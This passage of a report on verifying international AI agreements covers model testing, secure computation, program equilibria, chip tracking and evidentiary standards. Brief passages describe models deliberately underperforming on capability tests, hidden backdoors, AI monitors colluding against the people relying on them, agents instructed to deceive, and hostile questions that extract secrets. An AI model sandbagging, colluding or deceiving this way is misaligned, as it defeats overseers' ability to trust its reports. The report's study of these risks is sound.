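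Testers could also be allowed to retrain a copy of the model inside the enclave. If a little extra training greatly raises its score on a dangerous task, the model probably had much of the knowledge already. Retraining addresses deliberate underperformance better than asking more questions, but it takes more computing and creates a more dangerous model, which the enclave must then erase.

State B could also check a random sample of real conversations instead of relying only on tests. The model has no information about which conversations an inspector will later read, so it can't behave well only in those. State A would have to let a sealed system read its customers' messages, and sampling would probably miss a backdoor that State A used only once.

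Finally, the agreement could replace a promise about the model with one that existing mechanisms can check. State A could promise that every answer passes through an approved filter, and prove it by including the filter in the system hash. The filter will sometimes fail, as Anthropic's automated attacks on its own filters show, but State B would at least know that the filter was running.

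## Agreements carried out by software

The mechanisms described so far help one party find out whether another's claim is true. Sometimes the parties only need to act on a fact, and nobody has to learn it. Suppose three AI laboratories agree to slow down together if their planned training budgets add up to more than $600 million. Each can enter its budget into a procedure that all three have checked and that reveals only the total, or only whether to slow down.

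### Adding up secret budgets

*Secret sharing* splits a number into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when combined. The laboratories can do this by hand. Their budgets are 120, 310 and 250 million dollars, and they keep only the last three digits of every result.

1. Each laboratory splits its budget into three pieces. Laboratory 1 picks 437 and 905 at random and chooses 778 as the third piece, because the three add up to 2,120, which ends in 120.
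2. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each laboratory adds up the three pieces it now holds and announces the result.

| | Held by Laboratory 1 | Held by Laboratory 2 | Held by Laboratory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of 120 | 437 | 905 | 778 |
| Pieces of 310 | 662 | 184 | 464 |
| Pieces of 250 | 538 | 290 | 422 |
| Announced result | 637 | 379 | 664 |

The announced results add up to 1,680, so the total budget is $680 million. Laboratory 2 received only one piece of Laboratory 1's budget, 905, which was equally likely whatever the budget was. The laboratories should commit to their results before announcing them, or the last to announce could change its result after hearing the others.

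If Laboratories 2 and 3 work together, they can subtract their own budgets from the total and get 120. No procedure that reveals the total can prevent this. If only two states took part, each could calculate the other's budget from the sum, so keeping the budgets secret would require a less informative output, such as whether the sum exceeds a limit.

### Any calculation, at a price

*Secure multi-party computation* extends this idea from sums to any calculation on private data. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for two parties. One party writes the calculation as a circuit of simple logical steps and encrypts the table of results for each step. The other party obtains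 the keys that match its own data through an exchange that hides which keys it took. It then works through the circuit without seeing the intermediate values and decrypts the answer with a key from the first party.

Verifiable computation takes longer as the number of steps grows. Comparing two numbers takes few steps, but running a language model takes billions. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that needs about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours.

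A party can enter a false number even if the calculation is perfect. If Laboratory 1 enters 20 instead of 120, the total comes to 580 and nobody slows down. The others could require each entry to match a commitment to the laboratory's accounts and send inspectors to check those accounts, but they would then need the kind of evidence the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Programs that read each other

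Once the laboratories know the total, they still have to slow down, and each may be tempted to let the others do so alone. Game theorists call this situation the *prisoner's dilemma*. Here is a version for two laboratories, with Laboratory 1's payoff first:

| | Laboratory 2 holds back | Laboratory 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Laboratory 1 races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

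Laboratory 1 gets one more point by racing, whatever Laboratory 2 does. The same is true for Laboratory 2, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if neither raced.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program. The program reads the other player's program and then makes the choice. One program that he studied, which *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces back to work from the 1980s, works like this:

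```
read the other program
if it is identical to this program: hold back
otherwise: race
```

If both laboratories submit this program, both hold back and each gets 2. If Laboratory 1 then switches to any other program, Laboratory 2's program races, and Laboratory 1 gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always race are also an equilibrium. The laboratories therefore still have to agree on the cooperative equilibrium.

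Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy makes the programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how that copy works.

**Proofs.** A more tolerant program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will hold back, and races if it finds none within a set length. If its logic proves only true statements, nobody can exploit it. Why two such programs would cooperate is less obvious, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. If there were a proof that both hold back, each program would find it and hold back, so the statement would be true. The programs' logic can therefore establish that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem (1955), a logic that can establish this about a statement can also prove the statement. So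 the proof exists, and both programs find it if they search far enough. Duclaux and colleagues have checked results of this kind by computer in Lean. The approach suits short programs, but nobody can yet prove how a large language model will act.

**Simulations.** Another program runs a copy of its opponent and does whatever the copy does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a version that sometimes holds back without running a simulation. If it does so one time in 20, a chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average, and every program in the chain then holds back. A laboratory that always raced against it would get 3 one time in 20 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.1, which is less than the 2 it would get by holding back. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and the number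 of simulations can grow without end.

Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check each other could instead collude against the people relying on them. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. A designer who wants one AI agent to report another's misconduct may therefore want to hide each agent's code from the other.

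### Can AI agents read each other's code?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names removed, and 84.2 per cent with almost every meaningful name in the code scrambled. Newer models may do better, but an opponent can choose its program and would look for one that the model misjudges.

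The researchers also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for two games, in ten runs of ten rounds each. Before each round, an agent could read its opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive did not score much higher than their opponents. This is encouraging, but all the agents used the same model, so a stronger deceiver might have done better against a weaker reader.

These games assume that the program a player shows is the one that makes its choices. In practice, a laboratory could publish one program and run another, but attestation can reveal the mismatch. Attestation also makes exact matching more practical, since the laboratories can agree on a single file and each check that the other's chip reports that file's hash.

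### Secrets that disappear if there is no deal

An inventor has to describe an invention to sell it, but an investor who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment.

1. The investor gives its agent a spending limit, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
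2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over the price.
3. If both accept, the investor receives the invention and the inventor receives the money.
4. If either refuses, the environment deletes everything, including the investor's agent's knowledge of the invention.

A rival laboratory could use the same procedure to examine a safety technique before agreeing to anything in return. Stephenson and colleagues explain that a zero-knowledge proof would be less useful here because buyers don't know which questions to ask until they have seen the product. A buyer who wants a forklift, for example, might ask for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and end up with an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much, because learning that something is possible may be all a competitor needs.

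The environment's operator might steal the invention, so the design splits it among machines from different providers, and *k* of them would have to collude to read it. Suppose each provider's breach has a chance *p* of detection, and each colluder pays a penalty *C* if anyone notices. By the paper's final formula, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

*kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

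With three colluders and a penalty of $10 million, the limit is $210 million when *p* is one half but only about $11 million when it is one tenth. The formula also assumes that the chances of detection are independent. If all the machines use the same chip, one undetectable attack could compromise them all, and the physical attacks of 2025 show that this is a realistic concern.

The design also requires agents to be open when the environment is safe and guarded otherwise. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this by having ten models each sell ten inventions in four scenarios. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 2,000 runs, and another model scored how much the seller disclosed, from 0 to 1.

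| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not protected | 0.30 |
| It is protected, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is protected, and the attestation passes | 0.47 |
| It is protected, but the attestation fails | 0.09 |

On average, an unsupported claim raised disclosure far more than adding a valid attestation to it did. The effect of a valid attestation varied widely between models, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowering GPT-4o's by 0.53. All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed. The experiment used no real enclave, and a model may hold back for reasons unrelated to security. Still, it would be safer to have an ordinary program check the attestation and load the secret only if it passes, so that the agent doesn't have to judge.

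### A model as go-between

Multi-party computation needs a precise formula, and many questions between rivals don't have one. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of research groups that want to know whether they are working on the same problem without describing their projects to each other. They propose using a language model as the trusted go-between. The groups agree on the model, its instructions and the permitted outputs, such as "yes" or "no". The model must retain no data afterwards, and the system it runs on must let nothing out except the permitted outputs.

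This guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one because it depends on the model's competence. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a map-colouring puzzle on 1,000 random graphs, it was right only 35 per cent of the time. It wrote correct code for the same check more often. A sensible design would use the model to interpret the text and ordinary programs to do exact calculations.

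Duddu and He built a working version on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one test, a party supplied a document containing secret names and places, and others asked questions about it. Hostile questions extracted secrets from the unprotected models in 59 to 100 per cent of cases. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had a second model check every answer and rewrite suspicious ones, which reduced the rate to between 1 and 3 per cent. Producing an answer took two to three seconds, checking it added 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it added a further 29.4 seconds.

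If each hostile question has a 3 per cent chance of success, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one in 100 will succeed. The true rate could be higher, because the same type of model, Qwen3-8B, both filtered the answers and judged whether they leaked information. Rivals should therefore limit the number of questions and allow only very short answers.

### Deposits and automatic penalties

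Two laboratories can also change the payoffs. Suppose a laboratory that races must give 2 points to one that holds back. Racing against a rival that holds back then brings 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, and holding back against a rival that races brings 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 0. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the other laboratory does.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested such contracts with six language models in four games like the prisoner's dilemma, and compared the contracts with repeated play, reputations, and mediators that choose on behalf of any player who delegates to them. Without any of these mechanisms, the models always defected. Contracts and mediators worked best, while repeated play worked much less well when partners changed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents that had to write their own contracts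 did poorly in asymmetric settings. This matters for rival states, which are rarely in equal positions.

In these games the software made sure that everyone paid. Outside a game, a *smart contract* can do this, at least for money already in its control. It is a program on a blockchain that holds deposits and pays them out by fixed rules. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, apply the idea to companies that run AI models for others:

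1. The company pays a deposit and publishes each answer with an attestation.
2. For about one batch of answers in 100, a random draw requires a zero-knowledge proof of one answer.
3. Anyone else can rerun an answer and challenge it by putting up a deposit. The two sides then narrow the dispute to a single operation, as in refereed delegation.
4. If the company was wrong, it loses its deposit.

The paper applies the deterrence condition given earlier, with the deposit as the loss. If a batch holds 100 answers, the random draw would catch a single false answer once in 10,000 batches. The deposit would therefore have to be nearly 10,000 times the gain from cheating unless outsiders also rerun answers, which they can't do if the weights are secret. The performance figures come from simulations by the company DGrid AI.

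Smart contracts also act on whatever data they receive. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a misconfigured data feed that cost Moonwell, a financial service on a blockchain, $1.78 million. The paper also reports that only 2 of 13 proposed standards for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain were final.

### What the code doesn't control

A smart contract can keep a deposit or release a secret, and a guarantee processor can refuse to load a model. Neither can close a laboratory or detect training on a machine it isn't connected to. If the contract depends on a power meter or an inspector's report, whoever controls that source can decide who loses the deposit.

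Program equilibrium also assumes that the submitted program makes all of its owner's choices. A laboratory could attest to an agent that holds back while elsewhere running a second agent that races. The attestation would be genuine, and the first agent would keep its promises. Agents are easy to copy, so an agreement has to bind the owner and everything the owner runs. The owner must also be unable to replace the agent after reading the other side's program.

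A state that badly wants a forbidden model might give up its deposit. It could also order companies on its territory to ignore the contract.

Automatic penalties are dangerous for honest parties too. A contract that took the deposit after the first failed check would soon punish an innocent state for a false alarm. The contract could instead freeze the money while arbitrators investigate, but the two states would have to agree on the arbitrators and accept their decision, and software can't make them do either.

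## Undeclared hardware and layers of verification

Suppose State A passes every check at its declared data centre. Its proofs are valid, its replays match, and the network taps record no unexplained traffic. None of this evidence would reveal a second data centre that State A never reported. State B therefore also has to find out whether State A has declared all its hardware, which is the *completeness problem*.

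State A can let inspectors into any building they name, but it can't show them that it has no secret site. State B therefore has to look for the things a secret site would need, or account for all the chips that could go into one.

### What a secret site needs

A hidden site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 14 megawatts, because each chip draws up to 700 watts and the servers, network equipment and cooling roughly double that. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which has to leave the building.

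| What the site needs | Traces | How State A could hide them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | orders, shipments, serial numbers | buy through shell companies, or make chips that nobody counts |
| Power | a grid connection, a substation, fuel deliveries | build next to a factory or military base that already uses a lot of power |
| Cooling | large fans, warm water, heat visible to infrared satellites | build underground, or release the heat into a river |
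| Staff | recruitment, travel, messages, conversations | use a small team and tell the builders nothing |

By the same estimate, 100,000 chips would need 140 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. A site with 1,000 chips would need 1.4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect satellites and spies to reveal the broad outlines of a state's investment in computing and power, but not reliably what its computers are doing.

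The size limits in this literature concern which sites an agreement should cover, not how small a site State B could find. Baker and colleagues, for example, limit their claims to thousands of chips or more. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the MIRI report, warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with almost no loss of efficiency. If they are right, State A could replace one site of 100,000 chips with 20 sites that use seven megawatts each.

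### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so State B has far fewer places to watch at the start of the supply chain than at the end. A complete count would work like this:

1. The factory records each chip's serial number and the public key that identifies it.
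2. Every sale or shipment transfers responsibility for the chip to a named owner.
3. The owner declares which data centre holds it. Inspectors count the chips there and install cameras to check that none leave.
4. When a chip fails, the owner hands it over for destruction.
5. Each year, the inspectors compare the totals.

Nuclear inspectors already do something similar. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how facilities send the International Atomic Energy Agency an itemised list of their nuclear material, which the agency compares with its own measurements to see whether any is missing. For chips, the calculation is

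missing = made + imported − exported − destroyed − counted.

Suppose State A has made or imported a million chips, exported 150,000 and destroyed 40,000, and inspectors count 805,000. The missing 5,000 are only half a per cent of the million, but they are enough to equip one of the sites Scher and Thiergart warn about. The records therefore have to be extremely accurate, including those for chips State A acquired before the agreement, because an error in the opening stock would carry over into every later year.

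MIRI says inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately with current technology. Krawec rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware lists as low because no international body has the power to demand them. Both can be right, since Krawec's objection is political, not technical.

Smuggling cases show how a count of chips can go wrong. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says smugglers typically import chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and ship them to China. Some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a US case in which prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in 2025. If an eight-GPU server costs $300,000, that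 would be about 13,600 GPUs. The prosecutors also allege that the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors. If so, inspectors can't rely on counting boxes and should have each chip sign a random number with its secret key.

### Locating a chip by its response time

Between inspections, State B could check a chip's location remotely. A *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the signed reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 kilometres in both directions, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away:

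```
distance ≤ (10 ms × 200 km/ms) / 2 = 1,000 km
```

The chip is probably closer than the maximum distance calculated from the reply time, because cables rarely run in a straight line and signing takes time. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hong Kong. A slow reply proves little, since a busy network can also delay a reply from Malaysia. Each landmark's reply time limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, so with several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

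A determined state could also use a radio link, which carries signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The verifier should therefore extend the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

Even the smaller circle covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the area of India. That can be precise enough for US officials who want to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. State B has a harder problem, because State A's declared site and its secret site could both be inside the circle. To place a chip within 10 kilometres, State B would need a reply within a tenth of a millisecond, and signing the reply alone may take longer than that.

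The check also fails if someone steals the chip's secret key, as researchers did from server processors in 2025. State A could then move the chip to a secret site and leave a small computer with the stolen key at the declared site. State A could also disconnect the chip and claim it had failed, so State B would have to insist on seeing every failed chip.

Finally, a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*), and those chips would pass every location check.

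### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Congress has been considering compulsory tracking since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42–0 in March 2026. Accounts of that version conflict. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it didn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises a congressional press release that says it required the Commerce Department to introduce location verification.

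The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By November, the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final text. The bill was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence act, as it has every year for half a century.

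Nvidia has introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that customers install on their servers. It collects data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's method for estimating a chip's location also uses network delays. The software became generally available in May 2026. In November, Nvidia required it of Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status, and on 30 November it announced a broader requirement for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

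The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, half as many as the single large site in Cankaya's example. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse to comply. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia also hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will check locations during audits. Customers control the servers the software runs on, and only the two newest generations of chips support its cryptographic attestation.

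For an agreement between two states, the larger limitation is that this system works in one direction. It helps the United States follow the chips it exports, but it doesn't cover chips that China makes for itself or help China count the chips inside the United States.

### Six layers

Since every method of finding hidden hardware can fail, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that work largely independently. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The table shows what each might catch if the other five failed:

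| Layer | What it might catch alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in the chips | a chip doing undeclared work or sitting in the wrong place | an untrusted supplier; older chips may need replacing |
| 2. Network taps | traffic that the declared workloads don't explain | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| 3. Analogue sensors, such as power meters | more activity than the declared workloads need | needs trusted computers to analyse the readings |
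| 4. Whistleblower programmes | any violation that an insider knows about | depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| 5. Interviews with staff | contradictions between employees' accounts | some people lie well |
| 6. National intelligence | purchases, construction work and messages connected with a secret site | other countries can't easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors can help only indirectly against a secret site. If they account for all the chips at State A's declared sites, State A can't divert those chips to secret work without someone noticing, so it has to get chips for that work elsewhere.

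Layers 4 to 6 can expose a secret site directly, and Baker and colleagues think these layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They don't yet expect layers 1 to 3 to stop a determined state. The unfinished work includes ways to detect code written to fool a partial rerun, and small computing clusters that both sides can guard.

Using several layers to address the same gap raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose chip accounting has a 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret site, whistleblowers 30 per cent and intelligence 50 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the site is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 79 per cent. But a small, loyal team would make whistleblowers, interviews and human spies less effective all at once, so the figure could be much lower. Under the weakest-link rule, three good ways to find secret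 sites also don't compensate for poor checks on declared ones.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

A secret site is harder to hide when more people know about it. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others, 500 people give State B about a 92 per cent chance of hearing from at least one within a year. With 50 people, the chance falls to 22 per cent. Hiding a site is therefore easier if State A can build it with few staff, or if most of the staff believe their work is legal.

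The US Senate tried to encourage whistleblowers by passing the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026 and sending it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would pay people who report chip smuggling between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines, protect them from retaliation and require an investigation of credible reports within 60 days. These protections work because the government is separate from the employer. If State A's government runs the secret site, the whistleblower needs protection from the government. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to provide this, and suggest programmes with a narrow scope and private reports, so that employees can expose a violation without publishing secrets.

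Inspectors could interview technicians without waiting for anyone to come forward. They could ask each technician separately where they had worked and which machines they had installed, then compare the answers with the declared sites. Baker and colleagues suggest better lie detection might one day help, but they warn that governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies are the obvious way to look for sites that State A won't admit to, because they don't need its permission. But State B may have to reveal its sources to convince anyone else. Satellite images and public information are less robust, and Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements to the six layers. Still, Krawec rates a public database of such information as highly feasible. Researchers could collect company announcements, scientific papers and shipping data without any government's consent, much as nuclear inspectors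 already collect public reports. The database would be most useful for choosing where to look more closely.

### Where the Oxford and MIRI reports differ

Harack and colleagues ask which agreements states could verify. They compare what is possible today with what might be possible after five years of serious effort:

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
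| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | the same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | yes | yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computing systems | no | maybe |
| Regulate the computations in data centres | no | yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | to a very limited extent | to a limited extent |

State A's promise to run only approved models falls in the fourth row. One of the schemes Harack and colleagues propose for it would combine simple monitoring hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where they could check secret data.

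In MIRI's report, Scher and Thiergart rate individual mechanisms instead. They say physical inspections could begin now, and that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG, which would be added to existing chips, in less than two years. Most of the other mechanisms need years of research. But Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology. For example, if State A lets inspectors into its buildings, State B needs secure chips less.

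They also favour a simple measure against training spread over many sites: limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate with the outside. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to everything else. Suppose the slow connection carries 100 megabits per second. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and a token takes four bytes, the group needs only about 8 megabits per second to answer users, but sending a one-terabyte update during training would take about 22 hours. Inspectors could check the limit without reading any code. New training methods that send smaller or less frequent updates would make the limit less effective, and it applies only to declared chips.

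The reports disagree most clearly about the shared data centre. In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues think states could have a workable scheme within a few years without any speculative technology, while Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues, who have doubts about layers 1 to 3, are also more cautious than the Oxford report. The Oxford conclusion is best read as a forecast that depends on five years of funding and cooperation, which no one has guaranteed.

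The reports also disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. In its report, MIRI expects them to be effective, partly because they have a strong record in other fields, while Baker and colleagues describe their effectiveness as unclear. That caution seems justified for a secret government project, because the state can select the staff and punish anyone who talks.

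A third difference is how small a site has to be before the states can ignore it. Harack and colleagues plan for small data centres. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale work alone. This is less intrusive, but it works only if dangerous training still needs thousands of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a later MIRI proposal, illustrates the risk. It would limit the number of calculations in a training run and enforce the limit by tracking chips. MIRI acknowledges that better training methods could undermine the plan, because a hidden site could then achieve more with the same chips.

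### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

In September 2026 two participants in a long-running US–China dialogue, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published recommendations before a planned summit. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes three main proposals: red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over major cyberattacks, and a hotline for military incidents involving AI. Despite the comparison with nuclear safeguards, the proposals don't include an inspection body. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

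These rules would also be difficult to check with this field's methods. Counting chips can't show whether a human or a machine would make the final decision in a nuclear command centre, and no state would let a rival's inspectors inside to find out. The rules resemble the limits on AI-enabled weapons at the bottom of the Oxford table. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of automation.

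*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, explores how the United States and China could turn general goals into claims they can check. It divides verification methods into those based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and presents them as complementary. It also calls for research that both countries can trust and that involves public authorities and companies, since a mechanism designed by only one side may not convince the other.

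## What governments accept as evidence

Suppose State B's network tap records traffic that none of State A's declared workloads can explain. State B says the traffic came from a hidden training run, and State A blames a software fault. The other governments in the agreement have to decide whom to believe. They may all accept that the record is genuine and still disagree about what it shows.

### The five parts of an evidentiary standard

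An *evidentiary standard* is a rule about which evidence counts, who assesses it and how much is enough for a finding. A court can impose such a rule on both sides of a case, but rival states usually have no court that both would obey. They have to agree on the rule themselves, preferably before the first suspected violation.

A zero-knowledge proof that a sampled answer came from a listed model settles some parts of the standard and takes others for granted:

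| Part of the standard | What the proof replaces | What the states must still agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Who may collect evidence | trust in whoever delivers the file, because anyone can check it | who confirms that the log covers all the work at the site |
| Which instruments count | trust in State A's chips | the hash function, the proof system and the checking software |
| Who interprets the results | expert opinion on whether the model produced the answer | whether the proven statement matches the wording of the treaty |
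| How sure one must be | an estimate of the error for that answer, since a false proof almost never passes | how many answers to check and how to treat a missing proof |
| What follows | nothing | every response, from a request for an explanation to ending the treaty |

Governments can disagree about what an agreement's terms mean even when the mathematics is correct. A compressed copy of an approved model has a hash that isn't on the list, but whether State A may run it depends on what the two governments meant by "approved models".

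### How one alarm leads to two conclusions

Imagine an alarm that sounds in 95 per cent of cases of cheating and 5 per cent of honest cases. It sounds at State A's data centre. State C, a friend of State A, had put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent. State D, which has quarrelled with State A for years, had put it at 50 per cent. The table shows what each would expect in 10,000 situations like this one:

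| | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of cheating | 100 | 5,000 |
| Alarms in those cases | 95 | 4,750 |
| Honest cases | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Alarms in those cases | 495 | 250 |
| Share of all alarms that mean cheating | 95 / 590 = 16% | 4,750 / 5,000 = 95% |

State D is now nearly certain that State A cheated, while State C still thinks the alarm is probably false. Neither has made a mistake. In general, a government that started with probability *p* should move to

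0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

Now suppose State B supplied the instrument, and State C sees a 20 per cent chance that State B rigged it to sound an alarm regardless of what State A did. The chance of an alarm if State A is honest then rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24 per cent. If State A is cheating, it is 96 per cent. After the alarm, State C therefore puts the chance of cheating at only 4 per cent.

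A more accurate instrument would barely change State C's confidence. Even with no accidental errors, it would rise to only 4.8 per cent, because State C's remaining doubt is about State B. Three alarms from independent instruments that State C trusted would raise its confidence from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

Suspicion also weakens evidence of innocence. If the alarm stays silent, State D should lower its estimate of the chance that State A is cheating from 50 to 5 per cent. But if it thinks a cheating State A would have a 20 per cent chance of disabling the alarm, it should lower the estimate only to 20 per cent.

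How sure a government must be depends on what it has to decide. If State C is only 16 per cent sure that State A is guilty, it might support an inspection but would be unlikely to support sanctions. If the treaty's only response to an alarm is a severe penalty, State C will vote against the penalty. If the treaty starts with an inspection, State C and State D can both vote for it even though they disagree about whether State A is guilty.

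### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could detect its large tests, but converting a seismic reading into a yield was difficult.

Seismologists use formulas that relate an explosion's magnitude *m* to its yield *Y* in kilotons. The formula depends on the rock. Beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, the rock is older and colder than in Nevada and absorbs less of the seismic waves, so the same bomb produces a larger reading. Seismologists later published these formulas for the two sites:

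```
Nevada:       m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(Y)
Kazakhstan:   m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y)
```

A 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get more than 460 kilotons and wrongly accuse the Soviet Union of testing at three times the limit.

American analysts knew they had to correct for the rock but disagreed about how much. The treaty would have helped, because it required both countries to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests. But this exchange would begin only after ratification, and the Reagan administration refused to ratify the treaty until verification improved.

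In 1984 the administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", while conceding that the evidence was ambiguous. Moscow denied this and accused the United States of exceeding the limit. Many American seismologists thought the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment agreed. Even with the right formula, the margin of error was wide. If estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, a test of exactly 150 kilotons could appear to be anywhere from 75 to 300, and about half of such tests would appear to break the treaty despite being legal.

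The two governments tried to settle the matter with the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. One method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. This estimate depends on the rock around the hole but not on the thousands of kilometres of rock between the bomb and a distant seismometer. The scientists also took seismic readings to compare the two methods on the same explosions.

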